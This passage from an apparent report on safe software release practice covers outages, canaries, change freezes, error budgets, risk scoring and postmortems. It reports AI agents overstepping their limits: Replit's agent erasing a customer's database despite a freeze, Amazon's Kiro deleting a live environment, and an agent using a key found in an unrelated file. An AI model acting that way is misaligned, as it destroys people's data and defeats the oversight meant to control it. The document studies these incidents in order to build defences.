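Cloudflare changed the database gradually but sent each new file to its whole network. The gradual change made the fault harder to diagnose. Every five minutes the system built a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which ran on other companies' machines, happened to fail at the same time. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 UTC and had most traffic flowing by 14:30, about three hours after customers saw the first errors. In a later plan, the company put the outage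 at two hours and ten minutes.

The second outage, on 5 December, began with a security fix. Cloudflare was increasing how much of each web request its firewall inspects, to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers released this change gradually, and it caused no trouble. But an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers switched the tool off, which seemed harmless because it did not affect customers' traffic.

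Cloudflare's engineers switched it off with a system that updates every server within seconds. Nobody had ever used the off switch on that type of rule, and doing so triggered a years-old bug that made the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software return errors. The errors affected customers who used that version with a standard set of firewall rules, and who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automated alerts led engineers to declare an incident after three minutes, and they reversed the change within 25 minutes.

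After its November outage, Cloudflare planned to roll out configuration changes gradually, but it had not finished building the system to do this when a second outage occurred. It did not attribute either outage to an AI coding tool.

A short canary of a few dozen requests would have detected these faults, because nearly every request they affected failed. The canary would have had to include customers on the older software, though, since servers with the newer software had no errors in December. Both changes had to go out quickly. A bot file that Cloudflare renews every five minutes cannot wait two hours for approval, but the software can check the file's size before using it and keep the old file if the check fails.

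### Code Orange

On 19 December Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) announced a programme that would take priority over the company's other work. A new setting normally reached 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, and the company admitted that it rarely needed that speed. It promised to release configuration the way it released software, with staged expansion, health checks and automatic rollback. It also planned to make its products more resilient to failures in neighbouring systems and to make emergency access easier. The deadline was the end of March 2026.

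The programme then caused an outage. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and staff used to remove a block by hand when a customer asked. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated task meant to replace this manual step. The task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank in its request, so the server returned every block and the task began deleting them all. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, by which time Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks.

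Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not the task running on its own. The outage lasted 6 hours 7 minutes, mostly because of the repairs. Many customers could switch their addresses back on themselves, but about 300 blocks of addresses had also lost their settings on Cloudflare's servers, and engineers had to send those settings out again. Laravel, which hosts other companies' software, could not use the switch and was down for about 3 hours 15 minutes (Laravel, 2026). Hochstein notes in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) that a system intended to improve reliability contributed to the failure.

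On 1 May Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reported that the programme was complete, a month late. The company had built Snapstone, a tool that bundles settings into a package and releases it gradually. According to Cloudflare, most internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly. If new data is unreadable, the bot system keeps using the last good version, or lets traffic through if there is none. Cloudflare also turned the lessons into written rules, which AI reviewers apply to all its code.

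Cloudflare has also started to divide its systems by type of customer. Changes to the system that runs customers' programs go first to the machines that serve free accounts. Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments of this system in one week, often with several under way at once, which Google advises against. Separating customers limits how far a fault can spread, but it also means that free users bear most of the risk of new changes.

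Cloudflare says the programme would have prevented both 2025 outages, which is plausible because the new steps block the exact route each fault took. Cloudflare published no incident rates with the announcement, so it is harder to judge whether the programme has made other kinds of outage less likely.

### How well these systems work

Azure's Gandalf has the most detailed published results, though they are now old. In 2018 it caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' programs, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct. Li and colleagues report that no bad release of this kind caused a high-impact outage that year. Azure stopped 99.2% of the suspicious releases before they reached production and more than halved the time needed to release an update everywhere.

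For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms in more than 1,200 regional deployments. Two were false, and it missed two real problems, so it caught 37 of 39 real problems, or 94.9%. Li and colleagues report that it caught 99.8%, but that figure appears to be the share of approved deployments that turned out to be healthy, which is bound to be high when most deployments are healthy.

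By 2018, Google's service was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day. Davidovič and Beyer write that it has "likely prevented hundreds" of serious outages. They also found noticeably more postmortems among groups that did not use it, but those groups may have differed in other ways. They explain that a better estimate is difficult because when a canary stops a release, nobody finds out how bad the outage would have been. The team considered letting some failed canaries through as an experiment, but decided that the results would be too noisy. Instead, it studied large outages that the service could have prevented and added the missing features.

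The navigation app Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. This is well below the share of large outages that Google traces to changes, which makes sense because a canary can miss rare or delayed faults.

Meta's newer work is mostly about false alarms. Every code and configuration change at Meta must pass its health checks. Over one year the company cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by letting engineers try a new check on 30 days of past data before using it. Two senior engineers examined 500 random failures and largely confirmed the lower rate. KL and colleagues did not publish how many bad changes the checks missed before and after the improvement. That figure would help because a company can always reduce false alarms by loosening its checks. They also found that most teams never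 altered the default check, so improving the defaults did more overall than helping individual teams write better checks.

People also override these systems. An Azure team once bypassed a stop signal, insisting that some failures were unrelated to its update. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and the team then found the bug. Google's service has a related weakness because it learns what is normal from recent releases. If someone keeps retrying a dangerous change, the service will eventually stop flagging the problem. An agent told to finish a release could retry far more often than a person, so requiring an engineer's decision after the second failure would be sensible.

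### Limiting what an operating agent can do

A gradual release protects users only if the change goes through the release tool, and an agent that sends a deletion command straight to a database bypasses that tool. Companies can limit such an agent in several ways. Some evidence from ordinary operations supports limiting the pace of changes and rehearsing recovery, while the case for the other measures rests mainly on engineering reasoning and the few closely documented failures.

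The simplest measure is to give each agent its own identity instead of letting it use an engineer's login. Logs then show which actions were the agent's, and a company can cancel the agent's access without locking out the engineer. The company can also count the agent's changes and failures, which it must do to know whether the agent is safe. A separate identity doesn't prevent damage by itself, because an agent with its own account and full permissions can still delete everything.

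Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires, for only as long as it needs them. An agent investigating errors might be allowed to read logs but not write to any database. The limits also have to cover which files the agent can search, since the agent at PocketOS found a powerful key in an unrelated file. A company can keep keys out of the agent's reach by having a separate program add them to approved requests.

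Strict permissions can slow repairs. Cloudflare found that its own security systems did this in both 2025 outages, because staff could not get to the tools they needed. It has since built backup access to 18 key services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 people. Similarly, an agent could have narrow permissions in normal times, which a person could widen for an hour in an emergency.

Under plan-then-apply, the agent uses read-only access to prepare an exact list of what it would create, alter or delete. A program checks the list against fixed rules, a person approves anything risky, and a separate tool makes only the listed changes. Terraform, a widely used tool for managing servers, already separates planning from applying and rejects a saved plan if the system has changed in the meantime. A plan to delete all 4,306 address blocks would probably have alarmed anyone at Cloudflare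 who saw it. Plan-then-apply gives weaker protection when plans are long, because people skim them, and it works badly for repairs in which each step depends on the result of the last.

Deletion protection makes the system refuse or delay a deletion. Some databases cannot be deleted until someone turns off a protective setting, which only protects the database if the agent lacks permission to change it. Railway's 48-hour delay works even if the command was valid. A company can also cap the number of deletions. Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker that stops changes when they happen too fast or too widely. Cloudflare's faulty task withdrew about 22 blocks a minute on average, so a limit of 50 an hour would have stopped it in two or three minutes. The best evidence for such limits is that incidents in Google's data-centre networks fell after the company began to control the pace of maintenance.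 However, that evidence comes from conventional operations and has no comparison group.

The company can require a person's confirmation, enforced outside the model, for actions that nobody can undo. Telling the agent to ask first is not enough, because an agent can ignore instructions, as Replit's did during a freeze. The agent's request should instead go to a program that holds it and sends an engineer a message with the target, whether it is in production and the number of records affected. The program passes the command on only after the engineer approves it with a login that the agent cannot use. People will approve without reading if the agent asks too often, but read-only work, which is nearly all that the Kiro team's incident agent does, needs no approval.

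Backups are the last protection, so the agent must not be able to delete them, and they need testing. Walcer and colleagues recall that during a 2016 YouTube outage, engineers tried a risky way of shedding traffic that set off a chain of failures. Google concluded that teams should test recovery methods before an emergency. Hilton similarly advises teams that haven't done a rollback for a few weeks to do one while nothing is wrong.

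A backup test should include restoring the data to a separate system, timing the restore and checking that the application works with the restored data. If the last backup is 24 hours old, the company will lose up to a day's records even if the restore succeeds. A company whose customers could not rebuild a day of bookings by hand needs more frequent backups before it lets an agent write to that database.

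## Change freezes

During a change freeze, a company stops or restricts changes to production for a set period. This reduces the number of changes, while review, canaries and narrow permissions make each change less dangerous.

Change freezes are older than online services. When software makers sold programs on tapes and discs, mistakes were expensive to correct, so before a release they stopped all changes except critical fixes and tested what they had. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) describe this history in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* and note that researchers have written little about freezes, although companies use them widely. Online services release all the time, so they base freezes on calendar dates, incidents or the number of recent failures.

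### Freezes by date and after incidents

A calendar freeze covers a time when an outage would be especially damaging or when few engineers are at work. Many technology companies froze deployments at the end of 2022 (Orosz, 2023, *Code Freezes*). Amazon's Prime Video freezes them during big live broadcasts such as Thursday-night American football (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026, *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*). Meta has frozen code around Black Friday because usage is high and fewer engineers are available. It also restricts changes at weekends, mainly to avoid calling people in on their days off.

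A company may also freeze changes after an incident, while it looks for the cause or suspects the same fault elsewhere. Google froze changes to Service Control in June 2025, and the FAA stopped installing new routers after its ground stop in November 2026. A freeze makes diagnosis easier because any new symptom is less likely to come from a new change. Engineers usually have to change something to end an incident, so the freeze needs an exception for repairs. Netflix limits deployments when its cloud provider has an outage, according to a talk description on Sessionize.

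### Error budgets

An error budget is the amount of failure a service may have in a period before its team slows or stops releases. The team first sets a reliability target. A target of 99.9% availability allows the service to be down for 0.1% of the time, or 43.2 minutes in 30 days. A team can also measure the budget in failed requests. With the same target, *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a model policy from Google, allows a service that receives a million requests in four weeks to fail 1,000 of them.

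Under Thurgood's policy, a team that has exceeded its error budget for the past four weeks halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service meets its target again. The halt applies whatever caused the failures. If the cause was outside the team's control, such as a company-wide network fault, the team may keep developing features but cannot release them until the halt ends. Another Google policy, described by Google Cloud, blocks releases when the budget is used up and nobody has found the cause.

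The length of a freeze depends on the period over which the team counts failures against its error budget. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, compare calendar months with a rolling window of 30 days. With calendar months, a team that overspends on the first day stays frozen all month, while one that overspends on the 28th may barely be affected. With a rolling window, old failures drop out one day at a time. A team that is 20 minutes over budget can resume in two days if 15 of its bad minutes drop out tomorrow and 5 the day after, although Hilton and colleagues would wait until it had rebuilt a fifth of its budget. One outage that uses the whole budget would freeze the team for a month. They accept that this may be impractical and suggest at least a drastic slowdown.

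Error budgets limit failures, unlike the adoption mandates described earlier. Suppose a team makes 100 releases in 30 days, 5% of them fail, and each failure takes the service down for six minutes. That uses 30 of the 43.2 minutes of downtime in its budget. If agents triple the releases and nothing else changes, the team will use up the budget in about two weeks. To stay within it at 300 releases, the team would have to cut its failure rate to 2.4% or the length of each failure to under three minutes.

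The limit only works if managers who want more releases respect it. Hilton and colleagues describe a "silver bullet", a right to override the freeze in rare cases for a critical feature. Each use counts as a failure and requires a postmortem, so that managers don't come to rely on it.

### What a freeze saves

Changes trigger about two-thirds of large outages at big software companies, so a freeze removes most of the usual triggers. But a freeze can be worthwhile even if it only delays outages. Suppose 50 changes are ready just before Black Friday, each with a 2% chance of causing an outage, so the company should expect one outage. If an outage costs $1 million that weekend and $100,000 in an ordinary week, waiting saves an expected $900,000, minus the cost of the delay. Mockus and colleagues write that the main purpose of Meta's weekend freezes is to delay outages until weekdays.

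A freeze does nothing about broken hardware, surges in traffic or defects already in production. If Microsoft had frozen all changes in November 2026, it would have avoided the maintenance that helped expose the defect in its gateway servers, but the defect had been there since July. Most freezes also leave routine automation running, and the AWS outage of October 2025 began with that kind of automation.

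### What a freeze costs

Developers usually keep writing code during a freeze, and that code must be released later. Hilton and colleagues expect unusually many failures in the week after a Black Friday or New Year freeze, as the delayed changes reach users, but they give no counts. PagerDuty, which sells tools for alerting engineers, also describes a rush to release before the freeze. *The Real Cost of Holiday Feature Freeze*, by the consultancy CroCoder, found that about half of the pull requests from the last two weeks of one December did not reach production until well into January, but the data are CroCoder's own and the sample is unclear.

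Releasing the backlog all at once makes failures harder to repair. If each of 50 changes fails independently 2% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is

*1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%*

and the expected number of failures is 50 × 2% = 1. Both figures are the same if the company releases the changes one at a time over several weeks. When a single change goes out and the service breaks, however, engineers know where to look. When 50 go out together, they have 50 suspects. They can search by removing half of the changes, checking whether the fault remains, and halving again, which takes up to six rounds. At 30 minutes a round, that is three hours.

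There is also a 26% chance that two or more of the 50 are faulty. In that case engineers may remove one faulty change and see the service still failing. They could roll back the whole release, but this would also undo any fixes that customers have been waiting for. Real changes also interact, so a big release can fail even if every change in it works alone.

These problems come from releasing the backlog all at once. A company could instead release ten changes a day for five days after the freeze, oldest first. The last changes would wait an extra week, but each failure would again have few possible causes. In the Black Friday example, freezing would still save money even if bundling tripled the cost of the outage, since $300,000 is less than $1 million.

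Delay can be more serious when the change is a fix. In the abstract of *The Freeze Paradox* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan of Netflix point out that bugs stay unfixed and security patches wait during a freeze. Thurgood's policy exempts security fixes, which was a small exemption in 2018. AI now finds so many more flaws that a company that exempts every security fix may let through more changes than it stops.

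Engineers' skills may also fade if they go weeks without a release or a rollback, and they are most likely to need those skills at the first release after the freeze. This objection is weak for a three-day freeze but stronger for one that lasts three months.

### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Hardly anyone has published outage counts from before, during and after a freeze. The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases did better, but that finding doesn't cover short freezes. The best evidence comes from Meta, which tried to freeze only its riskiest changes.

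At first, Meta blocked every change during periods it called red zones, unless an engineer got an exception. Engineers objected because this also blocked harmless work, such as changes to internal tools. Meta then asked an expert in each area to list the folders where a change was most likely to cause an outage. Mockus and colleagues tested this on past data and found that blocking changes to the listed folders would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of the outages that changes triggered.

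They then built statistical models to do the same job. A model that scored files would have caught 56% of those outages while holding back the same share of changes, and one that scored each change as a whole would have caught 60.8%. The second model became Meta's Diff Risk Score ("diff" is Meta's term for a change). The most informative clue was whether the change touched a file that an earlier outage-causing change had touched. Other clues included whether the code belonged to a core service and how many lines the change altered.

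Unexpectedly, changes with more reviewers and better test coverage were riskier, probably because engineers had already noticed the danger and taken more care. Meta could not tell developers to test less to reduce risk, so it instead used other signals that predicted risk about as well.

Meta adjusts the share of changes it holds back to suit the occasion. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) report how many outages the model would have caught at three different shares. They also tested a language model trained on Meta's past changes. It reads the code itself, so it can identify a change to a comment as harmless even in a risky file.

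| Occasion | Changes held back | Outages caught by the statistical model | Outages caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekends | 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| Medium impact on users | 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| High impact, such as Black Friday | 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

A company that held back changes at random would catch 5%, 10% and 50%. The model is far better than chance, but at the weekend setting it still lets through most of the changes that cause outages. Engineers whose changes it holds back can wait, lower the risk or give a reason for going ahead, which a manager may have to approve. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a newer version, in which a language model answers 0 or 1 when asked whether a change could cause an outage. The software turns the relative likelihood of the two answers into a score, which a company can use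 to block a change, require more review or just give a warning.

Meta first relied on the file model for three days of record traffic in July 2023. The model held back 26% of changes, and engineers released about a third of those after giving a reason. Meta had no outages during those three days. In the following winter freeze, the model that scored whole changes held back 16% of changes, and engineers released just over a third of those. Compared with the previous winter, Meta released 42% more changes and had 52% fewer outages.

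That is an impressive result, but the model probably doesn't explain all of it. In tests on past data, holding back 16% of changes would have caught roughly 40% of the outages. To release 42% more changes while delaying about a tenth of them, engineers must have submitted nearly 60% more than Meta released the winter before. If those changes were as risky as before and the model caught 40% of the outages, about 95 outages would remain for every 100 the previous winter. Even that small drop assumes that Meta screened out no changes the previous winter, although it had a freeze then too.

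The rest may be due to better testing, engineers taking more care over flagged changes, or an unusually bad previous winter. Mockus and colleagues don't give the number of outages, so chance may have played a part. Their comparison also covers only the freeze, so it doesn't show whether the delayed changes caused trouble in January.

Meta (2025) says the score has helped it eliminate major code freezes, and that engineers released more than 10,000 changes during one sensitive event in 2024 that a freeze would previously have blocked. Elsewhere in the post, Meta makes the weaker claim that certain teams have shortened their holiday freezes. Some freezes evidently remain, because Adams and colleagues (2026) list a freeze among the reasons Meta's automatic reviewer will not approve a person's change.

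Meta had built the score to let some changes through a freeze. By then it had about 20 uses, and Meta had begun to apply it to AI-written changes outside freezes. Changes from approved tasks for its coding agent can skip human review if the score ranks them in the safer half of all changes and the task has had a clean record for the previous 60 days. Changes from less established AI sources have to rank in the safest fifth. Meta also limits how many changes each approved task can merge in a day, up to 2,000 for the busiest.

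### Other attempts to freeze less

Prime Video has tested a similar idea on past data. Kurup and colleagues estimate that about 5% of its production changes lead to an incident serious enough for a formal report, so a complete freeze blocks 19 harmless changes for each harmful one. The model they tested uses only information about the change itself, not about who wrote it. It flagged 79% of the harmful changes, and 93% of the changes it flagged were harmful. At those rates, it would flag about 42 of every 1,000 changes, and 11 of the other 958 would cause an incident.

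Those figures are probably too good. The researchers divided past changes at random for training and testing, so the model could learn from later changes when predicting earlier ones. They planned to run the model silently during live events next. They also found that the complexity of the changed code was a much better predictor of harm than the number of lines, so a short change isn't necessarily safe. When they asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a direct verdict, it found about as many harmful changes as the trained model, but only 16% of its warnings were correct.

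Netflix says it has replaced blanket freezes with controls for each service. The abstract of *Beyond Blanket Freezes* (Jain and Narayan, 2026) describes rating services by risk and building those ratings into the release tools. Their QCon abstract also lists test coverage, a confidence score for each deployment and a bypass that leaves a record. Neither abstract gives outage figures, so it is unclear how well this works.

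### Freezing agents

Agents make the backlog from a change freeze larger, and they keep adding to it while staff are on holiday. Suppose a team finishes ten changes each working day and can safely release 50 a day. After a two-week freeze, it has 100 changes waiting and clears them in two and a half days while new ones arrive. If agents raise output to 30 changes a day and work through weekends, 420 changes will be waiting. New changes then take up 30 of the 50 daily releases, so clearing the backlog takes three weeks. At a 2% failure rate, the team should expect about eight failures from the backlog instead of two.

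The easiest way to avoid this is to give the agents other work. Hilton and colleagues say that a freeze should give developers time to improve reliability. Agents could use the time in the same way, by writing missing tests or checking waiting changes against each other. A company could also limit how many finished changes each agent may add to the queue.

Freezes used to rely partly on people's habits. Few engineers deploy on Christmas Day, and those who do usually know they shouldn't. Agents have no such habits, and they now start a large share of deployments. In June 2026, Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, said agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier (paddo, 2026, *The Rollback Is the Product*). Many of these deployments are previews that never reach the public, so agents' share of production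 deployments may be quite different.

Telling an agent about the freeze is not enough. Replit's agent erased a customer's database even though it had been told about a freeze. Blocking merges and releases, as Meta does, stops a coding agent but not an operating agent. The company has to withdraw an operating agent's write access to production during the freeze, but can leave read access so that the agent can still diagnose faults. Before the freeze begins, someone should have each agent attempt a harmless change and check that the system refuses it.

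### Amazon's 90-day tightening

Amazon responded to the outages at its online store in March 2026 by slowing changes instead of stopping them. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that can directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to have two people review each change, record it in an approval tool, and pass automated checks against Amazon's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, called these practices temporary and promised more durable safeguards, some built on AI agents.

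According to the documents, Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders on 2 March, in an outage with its AI tool Q among the triggers, and 6.3 million on 5 March. The larger outage followed a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. A second reviewer would not have helped if the engineer could skip the review, as staff at Swedbank skipped their board. The reset addresses this only if the release tool blocks changes that lack the approvals.

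Amazon denied that it had added approval rules for AI-assisted work, and repeated the denial for Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The denial is compatible with the reported reset, which covers all changes to the critical systems, whether or not AI helped to write them.

Requiring two reviewers roughly doubles the review work on those systems, and the wait will grow by much more where reviewers are already busy. That spring, the same division wanted most of its teams to triple their release speed. The 90 days would have ended around June, but it is unclear whether Amazon then lifted the rules or whether incidents fell. Amazon could measure the rules' effect on incidents by comparing the 335 systems with similar ones that the reset did not cover.

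## Postmortems when an agent made the change

Before a company tightens its rules after an outage, as Amazon did, it needs to know how the outage happened. Engineers usually work this out in a blameless postmortem, a written review that looks for contributing conditions and does not punish individuals. The method relies on people explaining honestly what they did and why. An agent cannot do this, so when an agent made the change, more of the evidence has to come from logs.

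### How a blameless postmortem works

Once the service is running again, someone involved writes a timeline. In AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)*, a guide to Amazon's version of the postmortem, the timeline starts with the event that triggered the problem, such as a bad deployment, rather than the first alert. The writer also has to explain any gap of more than 10 to 15 minutes.

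The team then looks for the conditions that made each step possible. Amazon uses the "five whys", in which the team asks why the problem happened, then why that answer was true, and so on. In AWS's example, someone's action caused a problem because it contained a typo, and nothing checked for typos. The last answer is that the command tool cannot check what people type, so the fix is to add that check.

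Robert Blumen criticises this technique in *How, Not Why*, on Salesforce's engineering blog, drawing on research into human error. One weakness, shown in AWS's example, is that each question gets a single answer. If the person who made the typo was also covering for an absent colleague, the typo had two causes, and these questions would miss the staffing problem.

The review ends with a list of actions, each with a priority, an owner and a due date. AWS says the average is six to eight actions. According to *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book, senior engineers at Google check whether the analysis goes deep enough before the team shares the document widely.

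Agents can strain the postmortem process. A team that reviews four incidents a month, with seven actions each, takes on 28 new tasks. If agents double the number of changes and the failure rate stays the same, the team will have 56. Agents can also cause incidents to be missed. Google usually writes a postmortem when an on-call engineer has to step in, for example to roll back a release. If an agent does the rollback instead, a team that relies on this rule may never review the fault unless it also counts the agent's interventions.

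### From bad apples to second stories

Google traces blameless reviews to healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can kill. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, coined the term "Bad Apple Theory" for the belief that an organisation becomes safe by getting rid of careless people. He treats human error as a symptom of problems elsewhere in the organisation. *Behind Human Error*, which he wrote with Richard Cook and others, contrasts a first story, in which someone's error caused the failure, with a second story, which explains why the action seemed reasonable at the time.

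John Allspaw, later Etsy's chief technology officer, brought these ideas to software in a 2012 essay for the online marketplace. The essay, titled *Learning from Failure at Etsy* on his blog Kitchen Soap, asks engineers to describe, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what effects they saw, and what they expected and assumed. Allspaw argues that engineers who fear punishment leave out details, so managers learn less about how the work is really done, hidden faults go unnoticed, and more errors follow.

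Google's 2016 book made the practice widely known. The book assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted correctly on the information they had. It describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes despite thorough testing. The engineer rolled it back at once, received two bonuses from colleagues, and was applauded at a company meeting in 2014.

### Evidence that blame hides errors

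The best-known evidence comes from hospitals. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises a 1996 paper by Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, which found that across eight hospital units, detected drug error rates were higher where staff thought better of their manager and their unit. Edmondson had expected well-led units to make fewer errors. She reasoned that detected errors depend on how willing people are to report them as well as on how many they make. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in a punitive unit who recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad" after making a mistake.

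Suppose nurses in a supportive unit make 10 errors a month and report eight, while nurses in a harsh unit make 20 and report four. Judged by reports alone, the safer unit will look twice as dangerous. A company that stops blaming people for incidents involving AI should therefore expect reports of them to rise at first, and a manager who promises to cut that number gives staff a reason to report less.

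Eight units are too few to settle how much reporting depends on leadership. Later research on nurses also identifies fear of blame as a reason for not reporting, but *Assessment of nurse’s perceived just culture* cites another reason, which is that staff may not believe reporting will improve anything. If so, a company that never punishes anyone but leaves its postmortem actions undone will also stop hearing about problems.

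It is less certain that blameless postmortems reduce outages. Google says confidently that it has fewer outages because of them, but it gives no figures, and it was improving its canaries and other safeguards in the same years. DORA's surveys link better software delivery to cultures where managers do not punish people who bring bad news. The same people answer the questions about delivery and culture, so a team that is doing well may think better of its culture.

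There is even less evidence on whether companies finish the actions their postmortems list. Cloudflare's second outage of 2025 happened before it had finished a safeguard it planned after the first. To measure whether postmortems lead to changes, a company could count the incidents that involve a condition an earlier postmortem had listed for repair. The number of postmortems written does not measure this.

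### Accountability and punishment

Critics of blameless postmortems object that if nobody is to blame, nobody may feel responsible. An engineer who keeps skipping a check, or a manager who set an impossible deadline, could blame "the system" instead. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem*, which supports the practice, says that people easily agree with it but struggle to carry it out, because their reactions to an unexpected failure distort their understanding of what happened.

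Allspaw replies that accountability differs from punishment. He does not consider engineers who contributed to a failure off the hook, because they must explain it in detail and help prevent the next one. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this forward-looking accountability. This approach does not excuse everything, and sabotage, for example, would still be unacceptable. Dekker and others use the term "just culture" for a workplace where people can report mistakes safely but, in a definition quoted in *Exploring Safety Culture in the ICU of a Large Acute Teaching Hospital*, also know the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

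That reply works better for engineers than for their managers. Allspaw wants managers to learn how the work is really done, but he asks in detail about engineers' decisions, not managers'. Reviewers who ask an engineer why a risky change made sense should also ask the manager who set the deadline why that deadline made sense. Without the manager's answer, the review spares managers blame but doesn't hold them accountable.

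### Three explanations for Amazon's December incident

In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, reportedly deleted the environment behind a service that AWS customers use to track their spending. People have attributed the incident to the AI, the user, or the conditions that allowed it.

Public databases have tended to list the AI as the cause. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a monitor of AI incident news, attributes the outages to unauthorised changes by Kiro. But Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes one of the employees who spoke to the press as saying that the engineers "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes the dispute more carefully, but its automatic classification lists AI as the main cause.

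Blaming the AI is partly right if the employees' account is correct, because a conventional script would have run only the steps someone had written, and deletion was probably not one of them. But it makes replacing or banning the model the obvious remedy, so nobody has to ask why the agent could delete a live environment or why one engineer could let it. The explanation also appeals to people because nobody loses their job over it.

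Engineers can test how much the model mattered by running the agent again. They could give the same model the same instruction 100 times in a copy of the environment and count the deletions. If it deletes the environment 30 times, the model is a large part of the problem. If it never does, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean 15 deletions a month at a company that runs 500 such tasks a month. They could also repeat the test with another model.

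Amazon blamed the user for a 13-hour AWS outage, calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and the problem a matter of user access control, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. In its own postmortem guidance, AWS tells teams that find human error to go on to ask why the error was possible, and *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* warns against stopping at human error without training or automation to prevent it.

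In the December incident, the service failed because something removed its environment. According to Amazon, this was possible because a role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has not publicly explained why the role had those permissions, why nobody had noticed, or why one engineer's decision was enough to allow the removal.

Amazon may well have answered these questions privately. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that AWS wrote an internal report but never released it. The safeguards AWS added afterwards also suggest that it treated the problem as wider than one user. User error would be a more complete explanation if, for example, an engineer had knowingly switched off a required approval. Even then, reviewers should ask why the tool let one person do that.

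That leaves the conditions, which the table lists. The last column matters most, because a condition that nobody can change makes a poor action item.

| Condition | Evidence | Would removing it have prevented the deletion? | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A role with excess permissions | Amazon's statement | Yes, if the correct role could not delete the environment | The team that manages access |
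| No second approver | Employees' accounts | Probably, if the approver had read the plan | AWS management |
| The agent's choice to delete | Employees' accounts, which Amazon has not confirmed | Yes, on that occasion | Kiro's developers |
| Amazon's 80% target for weekly AI use | Press reports of the target, but none linking it to this incident | Unknown | Senior executives |

This explanation is the most useful of the three because its list of conditions includes both the agent's choice and the engineer's permissions. But a long list can hide the important conditions, and a team that always concludes "the conditions allowed it" may keep using a model that deletes things far more often than other models.

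In *Why I don’t like “Correction of Error”* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), Hochstein objects to the name of Amazon's process because it implies that incidents come from errors. In the December incident, each decision may have seemed reasonable to whoever made it, including using a broad role that saved time and letting an agent work unattended. A search for the error would probably have settled on the last person to act.

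### What the review should record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes sorting the causes of an agent's incident into three groups: how developers built the agent, the circumstances in which it ran, and its mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. It also lists the information investigators need to tell these apart. The table combines the main items from that list with a few others that matter particularly for changes to production.

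| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The instruction, word for word | Whether the person asked for more than they intended |
| The context, including files, standing rules and earlier messages | Whether the agent had wrong or outdated information |
| The exact versions of the model and the program around it | Whether a recent update mattered, and how to repeat the event |
| The permissions, and whose credentials the agent used | What else the agent could have damaged |
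| Every tool call, with its time and result | What happened, and in what order |
| Each approval, including what the approver saw | Whether approval was a real check |
| Targets and deadlines in force | Whether pressure affected the choice of tool or the care taken |

A postmortem's timeline has to be much finer than usual when an agent made the change. A 15-minute gap may be acceptable in an account of what people did, but the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. Approval times matter too, because an engineer who approved a 200-line plan three seconds after it appeared did not read it. Cribl's *AI incidents are decision failures. Your postmortem should reflect that*, a blog post from a company that sells data tools, suggests asking whether an approval step was meaningful and what information the reviewer could see.

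Teams have to save these records quickly. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the provider would keep nothing. If an agent corrupts a database and nobody notices for six weeks, the provider's copy of the conversation may be gone. A company that lets agents change production should therefore keep its own logs. These logs may contain customers' data or passwords, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the report and keeping the full one for investigators.

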